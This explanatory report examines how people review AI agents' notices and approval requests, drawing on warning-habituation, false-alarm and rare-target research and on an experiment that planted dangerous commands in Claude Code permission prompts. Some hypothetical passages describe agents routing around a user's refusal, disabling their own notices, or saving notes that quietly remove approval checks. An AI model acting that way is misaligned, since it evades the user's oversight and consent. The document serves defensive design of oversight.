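Habituation can also spread between similar messages, which psychologists call generalization. A user could therefore be habituated to a serious warning before ever seeing it. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) with 600 online workers, who sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, they had to click to dismiss a small notification about how they were doing. At some point a single security warning appeared instead, apparently triggered by an outside website.

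Half of the participants saw their warning after the first picture, before any notifications. The other half saw it after the fifteenth, having already dismissed 14 notifications. Two of the four warnings, a website's request for the user's location and a request to install a browser extension, looked much like the routine notification. The other two, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet that contained macros (small embedded programs), looked quite different. The table gives the approximate share of people who clicked through each warning, calculated from the odds in the paper.

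| Warning | Looks like the routine notification? | Clicked through with no notifications before it | Clicked through after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | Very much | 25% | 46% |
| Extension request | Fairly | 25% | 39% |
| Saving a program | No | 3% | 3% |
| Opening a spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |

Click-through rose only for the two lookalikes. The small fall for the spreadsheet warning could easily be due to chance. People also reacted faster to the lookalikes when they came late. To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People took about as long to respond to the duck after 14 notifications as they did at the start, so they were not simply worn out.

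The four warnings differed in subject as well as appearance, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effects of the two. A stronger test would show the same warning in two different designs. The request to save a program was also out of place in a task about sorting pictures of Batman. Hardly anyone clicked through it even without earlier notifications, which left little room to detect an effect in either direction. The evidence is weaker for the extension request than for the location request, because it passes the usual significance threshold only narrowly and on a one-sided test. Vance and colleagues accept that some participants may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

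A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and an fMRI study on the same question. It concludes that designers can reduce the spread of habituation by making warnings look different or require a different response. It also argues that habituation can spread even when people can consciously tell a warning from a routine notification. Users who tell a designer they can see the difference between two kinds of notice may therefore still overlook the serious one at work.

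This problem is especially likely with agents, because it's natural to give all of an agent's messages the same style. Suppose the office assistant uses the same grey line for "Saved a note about meeting times" and "Can now share documents outside the company". Only 2 of its 400 changes a month are permission changes, so about one message in 200 reports one. By the time it appears, the user is used to the grey line and may dismiss the message without taking in what it says.

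Habituation to other apps' notifications can spread to an agent's messages. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who received an average of 26 notifications a day, and software companies encourage developers to follow a common look. If a new agent follows the phone's standard style, users may already be habituated to its notices on the first day. Consistency makes software easier to learn, but little of that benefit is lost if the designer departs from the standard style only for rare and serious messages.

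Serious notices should therefore look different from routine ones and require a different action, and the agent should reserve that style for them. If every saved memory appears in the special style, users will soon treat it as routine. The separation also makes sorting errors more harmful, because users will learn that plain notices rarely matter. If the assistant saves "The user doesn't want to be asked about routine mail" as an ordinary memory entry, the notice will appear in the style they have learned to skip.

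## Working out how many notices a person can handle

To keep serious notices rare enough to stand out, a designer needs to know how many notices a person can handle and how many of those will turn out to matter. Both numbers depend on how rare harmful changes are.

### Why most alerts are false

Only 4 of the office assistant's 400 changes a month are harmful, so an obvious step is to have an automatic reviewer show the user only the changes that look suspicious. Suppose it flags 90% of the harmful changes and 10% of the harmless ones. In an average month:

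- it flags 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 harmful changes
- it flags 0.1 × 396 = 39.6 harmless changes
- the user gets 43.2 alerts, of which 3.6 ÷ 43.2 = 8.3% are real

The reviewer correctly classifies nine out of ten harmful changes and nine out of ten harmless ones, yet eleven out of twelve of its alerts are false. This is because harmless changes outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. In every 1,000 changes, the reviewer correctly flags 9 harmful ones and wrongly flags 99 harmless ones, on average.

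Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call the share of alarms that are true the positive predictive value. They point out that it depends on the base rate as well as on the quality of the alarm system. It is also the figure users learn from experience, since they see which alarms are false but not how the system performs when it raises no alarm.

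Catching more of the harmful changes barely raises the share of alerts that are real. If the automatic reviewer flagged all 4, the share would rise only to 9.2%. Halving the false alarms would raise it to about 15%. For half of the alerts to be real, the reviewer could flag no more than 0.9% of harmless changes, one-eleventh of its current rate. The share also falls as the agent gets safer. If the assistant made only 1 harmful change a month, about 2% of the same reviewer's alerts would be real.

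### How people respond to alarms that are usually false

Laboratory experiments have measured the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms lead people to ignore true ones as well. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to how often the alarms were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

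Manzey and colleagues tested alarms about as unreliable as the assistant's. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the researchers then told them exactly how often the system was wrong. By the second half of the experiment, the group with 10% true alarms answered about 16% of its alarms, while the groups with 70% or 90% answered almost all of theirs.

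If the user acted on 16% of the assistant's alerts and couldn't tell real alerts from false ones, they would stop about 0.6 of the 3.6 harmful changes that the automatic reviewer found.

The average hides large differences between people. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all. An average response rate of 16% may therefore mean that some users see a fair number of the alerts and others see almost none.

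Ignoring the alarms was sensible in this experiment. Students lost as many points for responding to a false alarm as for ignoring a real one, and they couldn't check which kind they had, so ignoring every alarm gave the best score in the 10% group. A user who would lose far more from a harmful change than from an unnecessary check should respond to more alarms.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check whether an alarm was true. In a second experiment with 80 students, Manzey and colleagues added a display that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds and stopped all other work. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, students checked nearly every one, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. But they got less of their other work done. In the groups where at most half the alarms were true, students sent an average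 of 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, though in a final experiment the benefit of being able to check depended on how much other work people had to do.

This is encouraging for changes that a user can judge at a glance. Someone who reads "Can now share documents outside the company" usually knows whether they wanted that. But no display can show for certain whether "prefers short, simple answers" will cause harm.

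Evidence from workplaces is more encouraging than the laboratory results. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss or delay responses to true ones more often. They had often acted before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the traffic. An assistant's user isn't already watching its memory, and only one in twelve of the assistant's alerts is true, compared with more than half of the controllers'.

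### Why people miss rare problems

A user who opens every alert can still overlook the harmful change, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The assistant's base rate is also 1%. The researchers suggested that after answering "nothing here" many times in a row, people give up each search sooner.

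Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment but gave half of the participants a key for reversing their previous answer. The twenty adults each searched 1,400 displays of everyday objects for a tool.

| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no chance to correct | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
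| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses therefore happened because people had already pressed the key for "absent" by the time they registered the tool. A user who dismisses an alert too fast could recover in the same way if the software let them undo the click, but only if they recognized the problem a second later. They might plausibly do that for a new permission, but are unlikely to for a reasonable-sounding note.

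Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty responses explained errors in radiology, where a doctor spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) nevertheless found that radiologists, too, missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer stayed at about 1% of the cases they read, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work.

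The laboratory and the clinic differed in other ways besides the number of cancers. For example, the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. Their result suggests that expertise and care don't remove the effect.

Researchers have not settled why people tend to miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues attribute the misses to drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026). They tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that much of the research on remedies has found the effect hard to reduce.

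In the experiment closest to reading an office assistant's messages, Sawyer and Hancock (2018, *Hacking The Human*) had people handle 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, with attacks hidden in 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. They conclude that when software removes most of the threats, people become more likely to miss those that remain, which they call a "prevalence paradox".

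Whether an automatic reviewer creates this paradox depends on what it removes. If it clears harmless changes and shows the user the suspicious ones, harmful changes rise from 1% to 8% of what the user sees, which should make them easier to catch. If it instead blocks everything it flags and asks the user to check the rest, the user would search about 357 changes for an average of 0.4 harmful ones, or roughly one in 900. Far fewer harmful changes would get past the software, but the user's review would add very little.

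Some kinds of harm can also be rarer than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who has learned to spot bad memory entries may still miss the first bad permission change.

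### A model of a reviewer who tires

None of these experiments gives a designer a limit on the number of reviews. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan proposes a simple formula for how a reviewer's reliability falls as reviews accumulate:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and r(ℓ) is the reviewer's reliability, the chance that they catch a harmful item. C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before tiring. Each review after that lowers reliability by a fixed amount, the slope, until it reaches a floor, r_min, where the reviewer approves almost everything. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every harmful item through the 25th review. Reliability then falls to 0.5 at the 50th review and reaches the floor at the 65th.

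The table applies this to one month of the office assistant's changes, comparing a user who reviews all 400 with one who reviews only the 43 that the automatic reviewer flags. It assumes that a harmful change is equally likely to appear anywhere in the queue, so the average chance of catching one equals the average reliability of the user's reviews.

| | Reliability of each review | All 400 changes | 43 flagged changes |
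|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews 1 to 25 | 1.00 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Reviews 26 to 64 | falls from 0.98 to 0.22 | 23.4 | 14.6 (stops at review 43) |
| Reviews 65 to 400 | 0.20 | 67.2 | none |
| Sum | | 115.6 | 39.6 |
| Average reliability | | 115.6 ÷ 400 = 0.29 | 39.6 ÷ 43 = 0.92 |
| Harmful changes in the queue | | 4 | 3.6 |
| Harmful changes caught | | 0.29 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.92 × 3.6 = 3.3 |

The user who sees about a tenth of the changes catches nearly three times as many harmful ones as the user with no filter. With the filter, the user misses 0.4 harmful changes because the automatic reviewer doesn't flag them, and another 0.3 because of tiredness. Without it, the user misses 2.8 because of tiredness.

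Turan ran the same kind of calculation on 125 actions by coding agents, varying the share of actions that a guard program sent to the reviewer. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending everything let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The safest setting sent 72% of the actions at a capacity of 50 and 64% at a capacity of 10.

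Those percentages are a poor target for other agents because Turan chose hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous or in need of approval, whereas only one in a hundred of the office assistant's changes is harmful. Turan also finds, more generally, that the safest rate is below 100%, but acknowledges that this follows from the assumed curve, which nobody has fitted to real people.

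The curve also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every harmful change, but real people make mistakes even when fresh. If the office assistant's user never caught more than 70% of harmful changes, both results would shrink in proportion, to 0.8 for all 400 changes and 2.3 for the flagged ones, so filtering would still be much better.

A more serious problem is that the model leaves out recovery between days. Spread over about 20 working days, 400 changes come to about 20 a day, which is below the capacity of 25. If the user started fresh every morning, they would catch all 4 harmful changes without any filter, according to the formula. The experiments on repeated warnings found that attention recovers only partly overnight, so the actual number caught lies somewhere between the results of the two calculations, and designers can't yet say where.

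Even a fully rested user would face the low-prevalence effect, which the formula leaves out. The search experiments give a rough idea of its size. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 30% of targets when they appeared in 1% of images. At that rate, someone reviewing all 400 changes would catch 2.8 harmful ones. Fleck and Mitroff found a miss rate of 19% when targets appeared in 10% of displays. At that rate, someone reviewing only the 43 flagged changes would catch 2.9. Searching pictures is very different from judging notes, so the similarity between these results means little in itself. But it suggests that if people do recover overnight, the main benefit of filtering is that the user reads about a ninth as much for a similar result.

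These calculations assume that every change is either harmful or harmless. Turan tested this assumption by having a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a designer should expect users to differ about which of the assistant's changes are harmful, and a more cautious user would want some of the 39.6 notices counted as false alarms.

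### When a notice is worth the interruption

A monthly total doesn't tell the agent what to do about a particular change at a particular moment. For that, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, offer a rule from decision theory: alert the user when the expected value of their knowing now exceeds the expected cost of interrupting them. They write the net value of an alert as

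NEVA = EVTA − ECA

EVTA is the expected value of transmitting the alert, the loss the user avoids by learning something now rather than finding it out later on their own. ECA is the expected cost of alerting. Because the software can't be certain what the user is doing, it estimates the cost of interrupting each possible activity and weights it by how likely that activity is.

Suppose the automatic reviewer has flagged an edit to the office assistant's instructions that tells it to "answer routine mail without checking first." One in twelve flagged changes is harmful. Assume that a harmful edit would make the user spend 30 minutes a day on apologies and corrections, and that the user would not otherwise look at the instructions for five working days. Telling the user now saves an expected 1/12 × 30 × 5 = 12.5 minutes.

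The assistant estimates a 70% chance that the user is concentrating on a report and would lose 15 minutes to an interruption, and a 30% chance that they are sorting mail and would lose 2. The expected loss is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 2 = 11.1 minutes. The value of interrupting is slightly higher, so under the rule the assistant should interrupt.

The answer changes if the assistant can wait for a better moment. Suppose the user will take a break in two hours, a quarter of a working day. Telling them now rather than at the break would save only 1/12 × 30 × 0.25 = 0.6 minutes, which doesn't justify an interruption that loses them 11.1 minutes. Horvitz and colleagues allow for this by letting the software measure the delay until the user is likely to be free. By the same reasoning, a permission that could expose documents within minutes may justify an immediate interruption.

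The 12.5-minute estimate also depends on the user acting on the alert. If they responded to only 16% of alerts, like the students whose alarms were nearly always false, the alert's expected value would fall to 2 minutes. Frequent false alarms therefore lower the value of every alert, including the real ones.

Horvitz and colleagues count an alert's disruption of the user's current task but not its effect on how carefully the user reads later messages. Turan's formula gives a rough estimate of that effect. One needless alert at the front of the month's queue of 43 would push every later review back by one place. The last 19 reviews would each lose 0.02 in reliability, so the user would catch about 0.03 fewer harmful changes. If each missed change wastes 150 minutes, as the instruction edit would over five days, the needless alert would waste nearly 5 minutes on top of the interruption itself.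 This estimate is at least as uncertain as the formula, but leaving the effect out treats it as zero, which is certainly too low.

To apply the rule to several messages at once, the software adds up their values and subtracts a single interruption cost, which rises with the amount of information. Several changes that don't individually justify an interruption may do so together. Horvitz and colleagues warn that the sum can be too high when the messages overlap, as they would if the assistant made the same mistake in three different notes.

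Applying the rule means estimating how much each message matters. For email, Horvitz and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1,500 messages, using clues such as the sender, dates and phrases like "right away". On 200 emails that one researcher had scored by hand, its estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with those scores. This was a small test on one person's mail, and email is a favourable case because people who need a quick answer usually say so. A harmful self-modification seldom contains such clues, so the chance that a change is harmful, assumed to be one in twelve in the example, is likely to be the hardest number to estimate.

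## Deciding when a change must wait for approval

An approval request is the strongest message an agent can send because, unlike even a well-timed notice, it can stop a harmful change. It is also the most disruptive, because useful changes have to wait too. The delay is worthwhile only if people reject the harmful changes.

### Permissions that people accepted without understanding

On early Android phones, anyone installing an app saw a list of the permissions it requested, such as reading text messages. They could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined how people used this list. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online, then met 25 others in a coffee shop and watched them install a coupon app on their own phones. The researchers revealed only at the end that they worked on security.

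In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The coffee shop results were similar. Of 24 people, 4 looked at the list, 10 knew about it but didn't look, and 10 didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about it said they used to look but had stopped.

People who looked often didn't understand what they saw. Only 8 of 302 survey participants correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Those who said they had looked at permissions answered 30% of the questions correctly, compared with 19% for everyone else. In the coffee shop, the researchers asked participants whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

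That question was hard because people had to reason about a permission that might be missing. To know that an app can't send messages, a user has to know that sending them requires a separate permission. Users of an AI assistant face the same difficulty with a request such as "Allow access to your calendar", which could mean only reading appointments or also changing them.

The list did help two of the 25 people, who had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and cancelled an installation because of them. Felt and colleagues suggest that a few such experts could protect everyone else by writing bad reviews of suspicious apps. That can't work for most self-modifications, because an assistant's note about one person's habits exists only in that person's account, where nobody else will review it.

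People may also accept a request because it looks like a formality. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) describes a field experiment that tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly, judging by how quickly they answered and whether they opened the help page. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary lowered the acceptance rate, although social psychology research had suggested they would raise it. Some of the extra refusals may have come from people who noticed that they had a choice, so a high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that a dialog is good.

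MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* suggests that people skip license agreements because they have no real choice, since anyone who clicks "Don't accept" can't use the software. An agent's approval request would have the same problem if refusing a change meant abandoning the task. The user should be able to refuse the change and still get the work done.

### Browser warnings that most people obey

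People do respond to some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data that Firefox and Chrome collected from consenting users to measure how they responded to more than 25 million security warnings. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the website anyway.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
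| The site may be trying to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm that the connection is secure | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all warnings in the top two rows were correct, but many connection warnings came from harmless mistakes in website setup. The higher click-through rate for connection warnings therefore fits the laboratory finding that people respond less to alarms that are often false.

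Chrome's users clicked through connection warnings twice as often as Firefox's, and false alarms don't explain the difference. Part of the gap arises because Firefox, by default, remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. Firefox shows two warnings and records a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome shows ten and records 90% for the same behavior. Chrome also blocked some important sites with no option to continue, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox's warning also had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, but the data aren't enough to separate the effects of these differences.

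Akhawe and Felt doubt that the number of clicks made much difference to whether people bypassed browser warnings. Firefox required three clicks to get past a connection warning and Chrome only one. But for malware warnings, Chrome required more clicks than Firefox and still had the higher click-through rate. About 85% of the people who reached Firefox's final confirmation went ahead, so they seem to have decided at the start. Adding "Are you sure?" to an agent's approval request would therefore probably achieve little, unlike the dialogs in earlier experiments that made people run the pointer over the changed text.

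Repetition may have mattered more. The most common connection error accounted for 56% of Chrome's connection warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired security certificates accounted for 18% of the warnings, and users clicked through those 57% of the time. Users also clicked through the common error faster. This looks like fatigue, but the two errors differ in other ways. For example, an expired certificate may surprise people on a site that used to work.

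These results show that people will stop for a prominent, usually correct warning, even in the middle of another task. But an agent that asks for approval is in effect recommending the change, whereas a browser warning is meant to turn people back. Automation bias may therefore lead people to refuse an agent's changes less often than they turn back from malicious websites.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

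The closest evidence on agents comes from an Anthropic experiment on how people approve Claude Code's commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no damage because only the text had changed.

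The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer stopped alone.

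Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned session length or the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, which would explain part of the decline.

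The 17% catch rate is more worrying than the decline. Turan's formula assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, but these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. At that rate, the office assistant's user would catch about 0.7 of the month's 4 harmful changes even if they never tired, so sending fewer requests would not be enough to fix the problem.

These percentages may not hold in other settings. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Laboratory conditions like these can make people careless. Akhawe and Felt note that two laboratory studies of an older Firefox connection warning found click-through rates of 55% to 80%, compared with 33% in their own field data. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory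 or wanted to finish the task. But Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its reviewer would have blocked in this experiment.

Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. It examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. A model graded the harm, and "serious" meant at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. Users chose which mode to work in, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

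Even with these weaknesses, a difference of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss. But the experiment favoured the automatic reviewer, because a clearly dangerous command can be recognized from its text and context, and the testers had no private knowledge that would have helped them. When an office assistant modifies itself, its user often does have such knowledge. If the assistant records that the user "prefers meetings after 10 a.m.", an automatic reviewer can't tell from the wording whether that is true.

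### Why approval rates are hard to interpret

Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests, which led Anthropic to worry about habitual review, but the rate alone doesn't prove that people click without reading. Only 1% of the office assistant's 400 changes are harmful, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Someone who approved 97% would reject 12 changes, which could include all 4 harmful ones or none of them. To find out which, a designer needs to measure how people respond to requests known to be harmful, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

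Data from web browsers suggest that people often consider what a request is for. Harbach (2024), in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, analysed four weeks of data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome. Users allowed well over half of requests to use a microphone or camera, but only about one in eight requests to send notifications or see their location. Harbach also questioned 25,706 people immediately after they responded to a request, and most gave at least one sensible reason for their choice. People may invent such reasons afterwards, but they can't all have been clicking "Allow" by reflex.

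Chrome also lets people leave its requests unanswered. Users ignored 43% of requests for the four most common permissions and dismissed another 34%, and in both cases the website went without access. An agent could likewise hold back a self-modification until the user approves it and keep working, because it seldom needs a new note or schedule to finish its current task. Asking for approval therefore interrupts work less for self-modifications than for actions, where the agent often has to stop and wait. Unanswered requests should expire, as they do in EvoAgent, or the user will eventually face a long list and approve it all at once.

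Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting. This is a much higher rate than for single commands, and it shows that users will disagree with an agent when they have their own view of what it should do. Someone who asked for a piece of work knows what they wanted, but may have no opinion about one of the fifty commands needed to do it. The gap doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans, because a plan may well be wrong more often than a single command, and a user may reject one just to get a better version.

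Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them all off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In those sessions, users would not see a prompt even for a dangerous command.

### How practitioners decide, and why repeated approval is not a preference

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use coding agents at work how they make these decisions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

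Their answers are more useful for showing what makes people look closely. About 77% check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when the request is unexpected. Nearly all are more willing to grant read-only access. Sixty-two percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full control of the computer. Interviewees also considered whether an action suited the task and whether they could reverse it. One who was wary of deletions relied on backups to recover from mistakes.

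A third of the survey participants said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval isn't good evidence of what someone wants. A person may have clicked "Allow" twenty times because they trust the agent with this kind of change, because they were tired, or because they had a deadline. The record of clicks looks the same in each case, so an agent that learns from it will ask less often just when the user has stopped paying attention.

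Drawing that conclusion would itself be a self-modification. Suppose the office assistant notices that its user has approved ten new schedules in a row and saves the note "The user is happy for me to set up schedules". The note removes a check that the user never decided to remove. The assistant should ask the user before it stops requesting approval.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent. It stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents often look for another route when blocked, which is useful if the user objected only to one method. But if the office assistant's user refuses to let it share documents outside the company, it shouldn't write itself a skill for pasting their contents into emails. The request should let the user reject the purpose as well as the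 particular change.

### A rule for holding changes back

Research on phone permissions offers a starting point. In *How to Ask for Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) argue that designers should choose separately for each permission how to involve the user. If the user can easily reverse what an app does, or if abuse would only be annoying, the phone should grant the permission automatically and show which app used it. If the user starts the action, for example by choosing a photo to upload, that choice can serve as approval. Only the remaining permissions need a dialog or a warning at installation. When the researchers applied this procedure to 83 smartphone permissions, 55% needed no decision from the user, 23% could be approved through something the user was already doing, 16% needed a dialog and 6% needed a warning at installation. They didn't test whether people then made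 better decisions.

Self-modifications need a somewhat different rule, because a change to an agent can affect how it handles all later changes. An agent should hold a self-modification for approval when the user knows something relevant that the agent doesn't, and at least one of these is true:

- nobody could undo the consequences
- the change widens the agent's authority
- the change weakens oversight of the agent

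How much approval adds to a notice depends on whether the change can be reversed. If the user can undo the change after reading a notice the next day, with no lasting damage, stopping it in advance gains very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved some permanent loss and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to report disasters than small mishaps, so the real share of permanent losses is probably lower.

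Asking for approval can be worthwhile for changes that could do serious harm, even if users catch few of the bad ones, but it wastes time on minor changes even if users judge them very well. As a rough calculation, suppose one in twelve flagged changes is harmful, as in the office assistant's case, and the user catches only 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers. If a bad sharing permission would expose documents and waste 40 hours (2,400 minutes), a request saves an expected 1/12 × 0.136 × 2,400 = 27 minutes, more than the 11 minutes the earlier example allowed for an interruption. If a wrong note about meeting times would waste 10 minutes before the user corrected it, a request saves about 7 seconds. Even a user who caught every bad note would save only 50 seconds per request.

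Designers can reduce approval requests by making more changes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed fewer responses from users. An assistant could similarly keep the old version of every note and skill, but restoring one wouldn't recall an email that the assistant had already sent because of a bad instruction.

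A change that widens the agent's authority needs approval because it affects many later actions. A user who lets the agent share one document can judge that document first, but permission to share any document also covers documents that don't exist yet. A change that weakens oversight may be easy to reverse, but the user has to know about it first. If the agent turns off its own notices, the user loses the means of finding out about that change and later ones.

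The condition about the user's knowledge prevents requests that nobody can answer sensibly. Zhong and colleagues describe a prompt that asks the user to approve an ordinary command to build a program. While the command ran, a malicious component would secretly read the user's login keys. Nothing in the prompt would reveal this, so the user's approval would add no protection. An office worker's approval of a new skill would add none either if the skill contained a long script they couldn't read. If such a change could do serious harm, the agent should not make it until someone qualified has checked it, because asking the user would only make them responsible for a decision they couldn't make.

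The rule doesn't allow an agent to gain authority without the user's consent just because the user lacks technical knowledge. If the user can't judge a high-risk change, it stays blocked or goes to someone who can. Users also nearly always know whether they want the agent to have the authority, which is relevant to the decision.

A more serious objection is that the rule asks users about permissions, which Android's users misunderstood and judged badly. An agent's user would be better placed to answer, because they would see one change at a time instead of a long list during an installation. Salerno's practitioners also say they look harder at requests for higher privileges. But there is no direct evidence that this is enough. An automatic reviewer should therefore check permission changes before the user sees them, and the request must make clear what the agent could do that it couldn't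 do before.

The assistant does not need to ask for approval of a change the user has already requested. Someone who says "archive my newsletters every evening" has approved that schedule, but the assistant still needs permission for anything broader, such as archiving all mail from unfamiliar senders. This exception will remove few approval requests about memory, since users seldom ask for an entry explicitly, but it may remove more about schedules, which people often set up deliberately.

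### The office assistant's approval requests

The table applies the rule to a month of the office assistant's changes. The numbers held are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Kind of change | Changes a month | Held for the user's approval | Example of a change held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory entries | 320 | 2 | "The user doesn't want to be asked about routine mail" |
| Skill edits | 50 | 1 | Submit expense claims without showing them to the user |
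| Edits to standing instructions | 20 | 3 | "Answer routine mail without checking first" |
| Connections and schedules | 8 | 5 | Delete old calendar invitations every Friday |
| Permission changes | 2 | 2 | Share documents outside the company without asking |
| All changes | 400 | 13 | |

The user requested the other three connections and schedules, so the assistant doesn't ask again. Another skill edit would add a script that uploads files to an outside service. The user can't judge the script, so the assistant leaves it out and refers it to the company's IT department. The remaining 386 changes take effect without approval.

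Thirteen requests a month is about three a week, compared with twenty a day if every change needed approval. Most would still be false alarms. If 1 of the month's 4 harmful changes is among the 13, the other 12 are harmless, which is slightly worse than the ratio among the automatic reviewer's alerts. But each request is about something the user has reason to care about, and they can answer it from their own knowledge, as with the plans that Claude Code's users often reject. The other 3 harmful changes would still take effect, so users need other protections as well.

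The automatic reviewer could still mistake the note about routine mail for an ordinary preference and let it through. A designer can guard against this by using the program's own settings to require the assistant to ask before it sends a reply. The assistant would then have to keep asking, regardless of what is in its notes.

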